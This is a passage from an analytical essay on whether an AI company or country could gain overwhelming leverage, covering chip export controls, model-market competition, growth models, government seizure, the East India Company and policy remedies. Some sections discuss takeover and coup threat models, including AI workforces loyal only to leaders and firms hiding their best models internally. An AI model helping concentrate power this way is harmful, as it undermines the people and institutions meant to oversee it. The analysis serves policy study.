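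Three months later the government said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 again. Lutnick linked this to the agreement under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling such chips to China. The government was now using a policy meant to hold China back as a way to bargain and raise revenue.

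In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20. Formal rules issued in January 2026 required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and buyers to show that they would not use them for military purposes. The rules also limited total sales to Chinese customers to half the number of chips Nvidia sold to Americans. Nvidia still could not sell its newer, more powerful chips to China.

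The Chinese government was not eager to accept. It had already discouraged companies from buying the H20, citing security risks, and in November 2025 Reuters reported that it had barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money. In August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no revenue from selling data-centre chips to China in its forecast for the next quarter. By refusing chips it could have had, China gave its own manufacturers a guaranteed market and made itself less vulnerable to the next ban. This is close to what Clayton and colleagues predict for countries that expect coercion. It also has the drawback they describe, since Chinese developers had to use worse chips.

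The main Chinese substitute is Huawei's Ascend series. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system of 384 Ascend chips with an Nvidia system of 72 of the company's latest chips. Each Ascend chip was about a third as powerful, but there were over five times as many, so the Huawei system had around 1.7 times the total computing power. It also used almost four times as much electricity. A country with plenty of power stations can supply that electricity, but it still has to make enough chips. An American official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could produce no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

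Training models on Huawei's chips has been harder than running them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training. In January 2026 another Chinese developer, Zhipu, said it had trained an image-generating model entirely on Huawei's chips. This suggests progress, though such a model needs far less computing power than the largest language models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap would grow to 17 times by 2027. His estimate relied on the companies' announced plans, which may change.

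Smuggling also weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This wide range makes it hard to say how much computing power the controls denied to anyone.

Still, the controls probably slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Critics reply that the ban also pushed Chinese companies to buy chips from Huawei that they would otherwise have ignored. This is partly true, but China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before 2022, so some of that effort would have happened anyway.

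The two uses of the controls also conflict. The United States can bargain with chips only if it is willing to sell them when China agrees to its terms, but each sale made for magnets or revenue gives up some of its lead. To keep the lead, it would have to refuse every Chinese offer, and then it couldn't use the chips to bargain. American politicians haven't decided which they want, and The Standard reported in December 2026 that Nvidia faced a new push in Congress to curb China's access.

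### How often did withholding work?

In each of these disputes the other side had some alternative, though not always a good one.

| Who withheld what | Alternatives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude for two military uses | Models from OpenAI and xAI | The military banned Claude |
| US military: its own and its contractors' use of Claude | Anthropic's other customers | Anthropic kept its two prohibitions |
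| Anthropic and OpenAI: full access to their strongest hacking abilities | Weaker models | No public demand, and more time for some defenders |
| US government: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Older Claude models and other developers' models | The government approved who regained Mythos 5 first |
| Anthropic: Claude for Windsurf | Gemini, or users' own Claude accounts | No demand, and access returned under a different buyer |
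| OpenAI: its models for Cursor | Claude and others, which already handled most traffic | Stronger contract terms |
| US government: advanced chips for China | Weaker, smuggled or Chinese chips | Probably slower progress in China, and part of a trade deal |

The clearest concessions came from SpaceX and China, both as part of wider bargains in which the side that had withheld something agreed to supply it again. The dispute between Anthropic and the military came closest to a plain ultimatum, but neither side had changed its terms by late November 2026. Both may have cared more about the principle than about the contract. Amodei had defended his prohibitions in public and Hegseth wanted such limits out of every contract, so each would have found it hard to give way.

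In the United States, the government had more power than the companies. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse a task, but it could not stop the Commerce Department from taking its newest models off the market in an afternoon. The government's power depended on Anthropic obeying the law and on the government not urgently needing the models. If switching off Fable 5 had stopped the Commerce Department's own work, Lutnick might have hesitated to send the order.

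The time it took to find a substitute varied widely. A programmer using Cursor could pick Claude from a menu in seconds, the military gave itself six months to remove Claude, and China was still working on its replacement for Nvidia's chips four years after the first ban. OpenAI's threat to Cursor was weak because programmers could switch so quickly, whereas the United States could still bargain with access to a chip that was far from Nvidia's best.

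Like the counts of sanctions, this comparison would leave out anyone who gave in quietly, such as a software company that dropped a restriction from its military contract after reading the September ruling.

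## Could one company or country get far enough ahead to be the only supplier?

The US military could replace Claude, and Cursor's users could have managed without OpenAI, because several companies sell models of similar quality. Both would have been in a much weaker position if the next best model had been years behind. Whether one company or country could get that far ahead depends on how fast the others catch up, and on whether AI itself makes catching up harder.

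### The market in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and the middle of 2026, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. In some of those changes, a company overtook its own older model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's scores, counts 12 changes from one company to another since March 2023.

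Open-weight models, which anyone can run once they are published, follow a few months behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. They seem to lag further on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for hacking skills, while a British government institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, sometimes without meaning to.

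A model half a year behind the frontier is good enough for many customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did valuable work with the R1 model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, can do many of the coding jobs behind Anthropic's growth. In July 2026 the typical leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the cheapest cost about 90% less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a home computer's graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A company would therefore struggle to profit for long from any fixed level of ability.

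The United States is ahead of other countries. Epoch AI reports that every model to top its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Even so, Akimitsu found that Chinese models accounted for about 66% of use in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models. OpenRouter's customers are probably unusually keen to save money, so that share may not hold for AI use worldwide. But many buyers will clearly accept a model that is months behind if it is cheap.

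The stages that come before the models are far more concentrated, as we saw with the machines that print chips. Akimitsu measures concentration with Hirschman's index, and American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equally large suppliers that would produce that score.

| Stage | Share of the largest suppliers | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
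|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (one company) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (one company) | 10,000 | 1 |

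The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, so it probably makes the market look more competitive than it is. However, nobody controls the whole supply chain. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the chip-printing machines, sells no AI models. TSMC, which does most of the packaging, would lose bargaining power if it had only one customer, so it has a reason to keep supplying several AI developers. The concentration would matter more if one developer bought most of the chips, because its rivals might then wait years for more.

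### How a short lead could become a large one

A lead of a few months could become as overwhelming as Cotra fears without getting any longer. Suppose two companies make the same progress, but one is always $L$ months behind the other. If capability doubles every $T$ months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

$$2^{L/T}.$$

A developer with a four-month lead has models twice as capable as its follower's if capability doubles every four months, and 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. If progress sped up this way and the lead stayed at four months, the follower would be improving faster than ever, but its models would be worth less and less relative to the leader's.

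Progress might speed up this much if AI systems took over AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that they would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper estimates that this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold in a decade, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers duplicate one another's work. In its cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year once AI has matched human researchers, or nearly ten-million-fold in a decade. Laboratory experiments and drug trials would slow progress, so the paper raises the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the cautious scenario still far exceeds.

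If AI also improved ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at today's pace. A country nearly six years behind in late 2026 would be defending its banks and power grid with models from early 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

How much a factor of 16 matters depends on what it measures, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that each year's improvements to the best models are worth about as much as a 30-fold increase in the computation used to train them. By that measure, a four-month lead is a factor of about 3, and a factor of 16 is about ten months of progress. Open-weight models may be nearly that far behind the best ones on private tests now, and people still find plenty of uses for them. So a factor of 16 wouldn't be enough by itself to make one company the only supplier. The leader would also need an ability that the others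 could neither match nor defend against, such as breaking into almost any computer.

### Does AI already speed up AI research?

The direct evidence is limited. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, added very-high-effort code on about 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. Help from AI is a likely reason, but OpenAI may also have hired better programmers or given them bigger tasks. Producing more code is also different from having better ideas about how to train models.

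Epoch AI finds that the best scores have risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024. If AI were already speeding up research a lot, we might expect them to climb faster each year. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, so the same pace would have taken the frontier to about 169 by November 2026. Globaia puts the frontier at 174. That could be the start of an acceleration, but it is a single score, and the margin of error for a new model can be several points.

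AI could be helping with AI research even if progress stays steady. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* draws on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced no faster. AI developers may likewise need more and more help just to keep up their present pace. If so, AI could be doing a lot of the research without making anyone's lead more valuable.

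### Outgrowing everyone else

A country could also pull ahead through the size of its economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that two economies growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If economies of size 2 and 1 both grew by 20% a year, they would reach about 4.1 and 2.1 after four years, and the first would still be twice as large as the second.

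This could change if AI and robots did the work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, and Forethought argues that growth would get faster as an economy got larger. The simplest equation for this is

$$\frac{dY}{dt}=aY^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-aY_0t}.$$

Here $Y$ is output, $Y_0$ is output at the start, and $a$ is a constant. The growth rate is $aY$, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If $a$ is 0.1 and the economies again start at 2 and 1, the larger one soon produces nearly all the output.

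| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 73% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 4.9 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output at time 5, which is impossible, so its growth would have to slow before then. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to make growth accelerate much.

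Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the others. Suppose the country of size 2 faces three countries of size 1 that trade so freely that they grow like a single economy of size 3. By time 3, their combined size would be 30, and the big country's would be 5. In this model, a country that cuts itself off can outgrow everyone else only if it starts with more than half of world output or the others fail to cooperate.

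The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Forethought thinks AI could raise that share quickly, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. A comparable gain would take the United States to about 70%. Together with its allies, it already produces more than half of world output. But an alliance trying to leave everyone else behind would make its members nervous, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology or binding commitments might hold such an alliance together.

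A country can pull ahead without its growth accelerating if the others hold back. In an example from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, automated factories can build copies of themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them are doing so at any time, so the number of factories grows by 75% every two years. At that rate, a country that began with a tenth of the world's industry would have more than half after nine years if industry elsewhere grew by 3% a year. If the other countries built the same kind of factory at the same rate, its share would stay at a tenth.

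Even an enormous lead might not last. Forethought expects a leader would eventually run out of better technology to discover, and the others would then catch up. A leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody can make more of while it is still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead permanently. Forethought is unsure whether a country with, say, 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of what is in space.

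### Copying and competition

Forethought's greatest doubt about its own argument is that competitors can learn from the leader's discoveries instead of having to make them all themselves. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph of how the model's performance improved with more computing, and that alone made it easier for others to build similar models. Competitors can also train on the answers of a model they rent, as xAI did with OpenAI's, and take apart any robot or chip they buy.

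Cotra's argument would be much weaker if copying got faster along with everything else. If capability went from doubling every four months to doubling every month, and a rival's lag also fell from four months to one, the rival would still be behind by a factor of only 2.

The leader might get better at keeping secrets, though. A LessWrong commenter on Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that leaks would become rare once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know anything worth leaking. This seems right about spies and employees who move to a competitor, but anyone could still study what the company sells. To prevent that, the company would have to give up most of its customers. Forethought thinks a country would need a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, because its own companies would be competing to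 sell it abroad.

Slow adoption also gives rivals time. If a hospital needs a year to test a new model and retrain its staff, and other developers can match the model in seven months, the hospital will have several models to choose from before it depends on any of them. AI can't easily speed up adoption. Even during the pandemic, the key American meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

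When AI developers compete, most of the benefit of AI goes to its users. Suppose the best model saves a hospital $100 a year and costs its developer $5 to run. If a rival's model costs the same to run and saves the hospital $90, the rival can offer it for as little as $5, which would leave the hospital $85 better off. To match that, the leader can charge at most $15. Its profit is then $10, the difference between what the two models save the hospital, and hardly depends on how much the hospital needs AI.

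In December 2025 the economist Noah Smith wondered whether AI might turn out like air travel or solar power, which are vital to the world but earn their producers little. By April 2026 he was less sure, as Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money and power?* explains. Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be pulling ahead of Meta and xAI, and he thought cybersecurity could widen the gap. A hospital can write letters almost as well with the second-best model, but a bank whose attackers have the best one may have to buy it at almost any price. Smith expects the same pressure to buy the best model in other contests, such as lawsuits, financial trading and fraud prevention.

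This is a good reason to think that a small lead could be very profitable, but it doesn't explain why the lead would last. A bank that can buy from either of two companies still doesn't depend on just one. The argument suggests, though, that the bank would have much more to lose than the hospital if one of the companies fell behind.

Ramez Naam, a technologist who spent 13 years at Microsoft, is more confident that competition will continue. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. People stay with an operating system because their programs run on it and their colleagues use it, but switching AI models can cost almost nothing. The dispute over Cursor fits this argument well, though a hospital that built its records around one model would find it harder to leave.

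Being able to switch only helps if there is another company to switch to. Suppose AI developers together earn 120 billion dollars a year after running costs, and each has to spend 50 billion a year on training to keep up. If they share the market equally, two developers can survive but three can't. If training rises to 70 billion, there is room for only one. Akimitsu cites work by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who found that economies of scale push the market for advanced AI models towards concentration. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant companies could also absorb their rivals in a bust like those of the railroads, unless regulators act first.

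### A better model doesn't come with factories

A company with the only frontier model would still not control production. It might design the best tractor, but others would own the steelworks, the power station and the farm. Forethought gives the example of American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for this work, the factories' owners might keep most of the profit. A single AI company could take most of it for itself. In either case, the robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there.

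The AI company could use its profits to buy factories, but Forethought estimates that the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. It imagines a company that has acquired $1 trillion of this and expects a rival to match its AI in nine months. If the company's machines could double in number every month, it would have $512 trillion worth by the time the rival caught up, more than everyone else combined. If they took a year to double, which is Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI reaches human level, it would have only $1.7 trillion worth. Forethought later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible than it had before, because the company's AI might by then be well beyond human level.

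*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their total mass in less than a week under ideal conditions, so very fast copying is physically possible. But the paper also compares the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person, and people would have to build the first capable ones.

Electricity is a more immediate limit. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008, and that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Another limit is materials such as gallium, a metal that some chips need. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. An AI company with brilliant engineers might get around both limits, perhaps by building its own generators or designing chips without gallium, but until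 then it would depend on other people.

These bottlenecks can also protect a leader. If a new data centre has to wait five years for power, a company that has already connected most of the large ones doesn't need to worry much about newcomers. So although physical limits make it harder for one company to take over the economy, they may help a leader remain the only supplier of AI.

### What would tell the two views apart?

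It helps to track both followers' lag in months and the pace of progress. If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, the leader is getting further ahead, as Cotra expects. If the lag shrinks in proportion, followers are keeping up by copying. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026, a change too small to conclude much from. The gap in scores matters too, because the best scores rise in jumps. The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch's index, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's average pace.

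Published scores could miss the most important case, a company that keeps its best model for its own research. Its public products would be only a few weeks ahead of everyone else's, or even slightly behind. Outsiders would learn more from how long the company uses a model internally before releasing it, and how much of its computing power it keeps for itself. If both rose sharply while customers complained of shortages, public rankings would no longer be a good guide to who was ahead.

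Prices are also evidence of whether one supplier is far ahead. In a competitive market, the best model should cost only a little more than the next best, unless customers need the best one to beat an opponent. Hospitals and farms rarely have that need, so if they began to pay several times as much for the leader's model, they would presumably have found the alternatives inadequate.

The main indicators of who will control production are how long automated factories take to double and who owns the new ones. If they double every two years and belong to thousands of firms in dozens of countries, even a company with a monopoly on the best AI would have to bargain with many of those firms. If they double every few months and AI companies own most of them, other countries might have little left to bargain with after only a year or two.

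## What could stop such an owner, and at what cost?

Even a company that owned the only frontier model and a fast-growing stock of factories would be subject to some country's laws. A government with police and an army can regulate such a company, tax it or seize its computers. This is the best reason to doubt that a private owner could dictate terms to everyone else. But the government, or whoever leads it, might then be able to dictate terms instead.

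### What a government can do to an owner

Owners have property because courts and police protect it, so a legislature can change what ownership allows. Governments have also taken over whole industries. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of the American railways, which were struggling with wartime traffic, and the government gave them back in March 1920. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that no law gave him this power, and the owners got their mills back.

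A government that seizes an industry may struggle to run it. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left and Britain organised a boycott. The historian Daniel Yergin reports that Iranian output fell from 666,000 barrels a day in 1950 to 20,000 in 1952. A government that seized an AI company would get its data centres, but the company might have encrypted the model's parameters, and the engineers might refuse to help. The government would have a better chance of running the system if it acted while other companies could still supply what it needed.

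Taxes are less useful against leverage than they look, because a tax on all of a firm's profits makes it cheaper for the firm to walk away. The invented firm earns 10 a year from the region and could earn 8 elsewhere, so a break costs it 2. A 50% tax would cut these figures to 5 and 4, and a break would cost it only 1, while the region would still lose 70. Using the tax to pay for new clinics would help.

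A rich owner can also campaign against a tax before it becomes law. The Jakarta Post's *Taxing oligarchs is not enough* (2026) reports that Californians rejected a one-time 5% tax on billionaires in November 2026 after opponents spent $378 million to defeat it. The campaign cost far less than the tens of billions of dollars that the state's legislative analyst had expected the tax to raise. This doesn't show that the money decided the vote, because voters may have had their own objections.

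Governments may also be too slow. Rose Hadshar, quoted in Qureshi's summary of her 80,000 Hours interview, doubts that checks and balances designed for human speeds will work at the speed of AI. Eight weeks was quick for the Supreme Court, but if a company's AI doubled in capability every month, it would be almost four times as capable by the time such a ruling arrived.

### When the government becomes the controller

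If the region's governor seized the firm's systems, she would decide whether they kept working, and the region would still lose 70 if they stopped. Patients in a district that voted against her might wait longer for surgery. Voters could remove her and judges could overrule her, which they can't do to the firm's directors, but only if the people and machines that carry out her orders would obey the voters and judges instead.

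In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains why autocrats have struggled to get obedience from their subordinates. A dictator needs police, censors and officials, any of whom may steal, leak or conspire. The most capable are the most dangerous, since a general who wins wars could also lead a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to choose loyal people over talented ones, so their states govern badly. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI might let a dictator watch his subordinates more closely or replace them.

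China tried an AI system called Zero Trust, which searched government databases for signs of corruption among officials. The South China Morning Post reported in 2019 that it had caught 8,721 officials, but that several local governments had switched it off, partly because it made officials uneasy. Officials who can switch off their own surveillance still have some power over their superiors, but they would lose it if the same AI also did their jobs.

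Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that an AI workforce could be loyal only to an institution's leaders. A president who took over a company's obedient systems might acquire such a workforce. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering its government. If that happened, the executive branch could decide what values the models have and who may use them.

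Amodei shares some of this worry. In a CBS interview quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of AI companies, he said one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could. He would prefer oversight by several democratically elected governments, which he said would take years. Obsolete objects that he also expects extremely powerful AI as early as next year, so his own company would make the important decisions in the meantime. That seems a fair criticism of the timetable, but joint oversight could still be a good idea if progress turns out to be slower.

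A government could also divide control of the systems it takes over. Suppose five officials must all approve any order to cut off a district, and each would go along with an unlawful order half the time. If they decide independently, an unlawful order would get through about 3% of the time. But if each official is out of reach 4% of the time, the same rule would delay 18% of lawful emergency orders. And if the president appoints all five, they are unlikely to decide independently.

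### Putting numbers on the danger

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay in Forethought's newsletter of 26 November 2026, the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) tries to estimate which of these dangers is greater. The essay puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Heads of government play a part in more than half of that probability. In the two most likely scenarios, an autocracy gets ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies.

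Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%. nonplus says the figure is low because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

These estimates assume that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Someone who thought there was only a 50% chance of both would put the risk from these routes at about 12%, not 23%. The numbers combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. The estimates are one person's judgement, so the difference between 23% and, say, 15% means very little.

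The reason for ranking governments above companies is more useful than the numbers, because we can ask when it would fail. It would fail if a company hid its best models, since a government couldn't see the company becoming too powerful. It could also fail if a company ran the government's army, since the government couldn't easily stop it. The 8% counts only cases where a company controls humanity's future, so it leaves out a company that gains enough leverage to get one law after another repealed.

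### A company that became a government

The English East India Company is a useful test of this argument because it gained the powers of a state. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Charles II later allowed it to raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers. In 1757 its army, led by Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after Clive conspired with one of the ruler's commanders and local bankers.

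In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The company could now buy Indian goods with that revenue instead of silver from Britain. The taxes also paid for soldiers, most of them Indian, who conquered more territory for the company to tax. The historian William Dalrymple puts the company's army at around 200,000 by the start of the nineteenth century, about twice the size of Britain's own.

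The people of Bengal had no say in any of this. A famine began in 1769 and killed a large part of the population, though estimates range from one million to ten million deaths. The company kept collecting taxes, and its governor, Warren Hastings, reported in 1772 that it had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine.

The East India Company ran short of money in 1772, which gave Parliament a chance to intervene. Parliament lent the company £1.4 million and in return limited dividends and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about governing India. In 1784 it set up a board of ministers that could overrule the directors on war, government and taxes. It ended the company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and stopped the company trading altogether in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territory and army.

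This history supports nonplus's claim that a company finds it hard to escape its own government. The East India Company had a huge army but still needed loans and the Royal Navy's protection, and from 1793 its charter came up for renewal every twenty years. Its directors lived in London, where ministers could reach them. A controller whose machines made most of what it wanted would need less from its government, but its directors would still have to live where some government could reach them.

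British ministers took 27 years after Plassey to get real control over the East India Company's government in India, and another 74 to replace it. Most Indians still had nothing like a vote afterward, because the Crown took over and ruled until 1947. The most useful part of the example may be the company's charter, which had to be renewed. When a permit expires, the owner has to ask the government for a new one, so the government doesn't have to start a fight to take away a permanent right.

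### Selling what the company uses itself

Most proposals for AI try to limit an owner's leverage without a seizure. Cotra, for example, proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, which would make it harder to build up a secret lead.

The duty would not give outsiders as much AI labour as the company has. If a company's data centres can run a million copies of a model and it keeps 900,000 for its own research, all its customers together get 100,000, which is a ninth of the company's labour from the same model. The company could also charge a price that nobody would pay. To deal with both problems, a law would have to regulate prices and reserve some computing for customers, much as governments do with electricity networks.

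The main harm is to safety. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders while also using the model itself. A strict version of Cotra's rule would have forced the company to choose between selling the model to everyone and not using it at all. That might be useful, since it would give a company a reason to make a model safe before relying on it, but it would also slow down defensive work. An exception for vetted buyers would solve this problem, but someone would have to choose the buyers.

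### Obeying the law instead of the owner

Cotra also proposes training AI systems to obey the law instead of the company. A model trained this way would refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers and clerks can. This would remove much of the leverage that comes from threats of harm. If the invented firm's systems refused to break into the port's computers, the firm could not threaten to stop the cranes.

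A perfectly law-abiding AI system would do little to stop the firm from withholding its services. No law requires the firm to renew its contract in March, so the system would help it close the clinics. Legislators would first have to create a legal duty to supply, and they might hesitate while they depend on the firm.

Laws are also often unclear. Federal judges disagreed about whether the Pentagon could lawfully ban Claude, and an AI system might have to answer a question like that in seconds. A company that works in forty countries would need to decide which country's laws its models follow. In a dictatorship, the law may require AI systems to show the same obedience that makes people fear a single controller.

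Davidson and colleagues therefore propose more than obedience to existing law. They want institutions to write rules for the legitimate use of AI, enforce them with technical measures, and give several groups enough AI to stop a coup. The last measure protects people even if the rules fail, but more organisations would then have very capable systems.

### A duty to supply

Competition law sometimes forces a dominant company to deal with people it would rather refuse. Otter Tail Power sold electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of them decided to run their own local networks, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or carry other suppliers' power over its lines. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that these refusals were illegal.

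A similar duty for AI would directly limit the firm's ability to withhold service. If the firm had to supply every region on the same published terms, it could not ask one region to repeal an audit law, or offer another region a free hospital for staying out of a boycott.

However, courts have become wary of duties to share. The US Supreme Court warned in *Verizon v. Trinko*, a 2004 case about telephone networks, that forced sharing can weaken the incentive to invest and makes judges act as central planners. European law requires a dominant firm to share some assets, but the EU's highest court said in the 1998 *Bronner* case that a service normally had to be indispensable before its owner had to share it. No AI model is indispensable while customers can choose from several. The duty would therefore apply only after one supplier had pulled far ahead, and a case might then take years.

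The Supreme Court's worry that a duty to share would discourage investment can be serious. Suppose a developer can spend $50 billion training a model, with a 40% chance of success. If success would earn it $150 billion as the only seller, it can expect $60 billion, so the attempt is worthwhile. If a duty to share would cut those earnings to $100 billion, it can expect only $40 billion and won't try. A developer with a better than 50% chance of success would still go ahead, so how much investment is lost depends on how risky frontier training is.

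Forcing a company to share one asset may also fail to open its market to rivals. In 1956 the American government made the Bell telephone company license its existing patents without royalties. The economist Martin Watzinger and his colleagues found in 2020 that this increased innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Bell could still keep rivals out of the telephone business in other ways. An AI company forced to share its models might likewise keep customers dependent through its chips or medical records.

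### Public computers and open models

Other measures would improve people's fallback so that they no longer had to rely on the owner. IPS Journal's *Enough is enough* calls for publicly owned and accountable alternatives to private AI. If the region had its own data centre and could run substitutes worth 60 a year instead of 30, it would lose 40 instead of 70 if it broke with the firm.

Public computing on this scale is expensive. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that August that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, so the fund alone would pay for less than half of one. Governments appear to be far from matching the cloud companies, judging by Stead and Hobbs's figures on who owns the world's AI computing. But to keep hospitals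 running in an emergency, a government needs only enough computing for its hospitals and a model that will run on it.

Open-weight models could give everyone a fallback. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so each release permanently improves that fallback. Open models trail the leading ones by four months on average, so a hospital that refused the leading company's terms could still use a model only a few months behind. This protection lasts only if someone keeps publishing good models. If the developer of an open model decided to sell the next one privately, the hospital would fall further behind every month.

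Both measures also have political drawbacks. Officials could deny access to public computers, for example to a university that criticised them, unless an independent body decided who could use the machines. Nobody can recall an open model after its release, even if researchers discover that it helps people make weapons.

### Sharing the profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues propose that AI companies promise now to give away part of any extraordinary profits they make later. Under one illustrative schedule, a company would give away nothing from yearly profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything beyond that.

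A company that had promised to share very large profits would owe about $371 billion, or 12% of its profits, if it earned $3 trillion when world output was $120 trillion. A company might sign because the promise costs little while such profits remain unlikely, and because signing could improve its reputation. Enforcing the promise would be harder, since a company earning $3 trillion a year could afford a long court case or might move the profits to another business that never signed.

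The clause would reduce poverty but leave the owner with most of its power. It could also add to the owner's leverage. If the company chose which hospitals received the $371 billion, every hospital would have a reason to please it. An independent trust that distributed the money by fixed rules would avoid this.

Giving people shares has a similar limitation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has proposed capital accounts, wage insurance and a larger social safety net. In The Jakarta Post, the economist Mariana Mazzucato notes that the public paid for much of the early research behind AI but holds no stake in the profits. If a $1.5 trillion company paid shareholders 4% a year, a 10% public stake would bring in $6 billion a year, or about $22 per American adult. The stake could be worth far more if AI companies came to earn most of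 a country's income.

A public fund could stop the directors from closing clinics if its stake came with enough votes, but whoever controlled the fund might then control the company. Splitting the votes among several independent funds would make it harder for anyone to gain that control, but it would also slow the company's decisions.

### Inspectors with the power to say no

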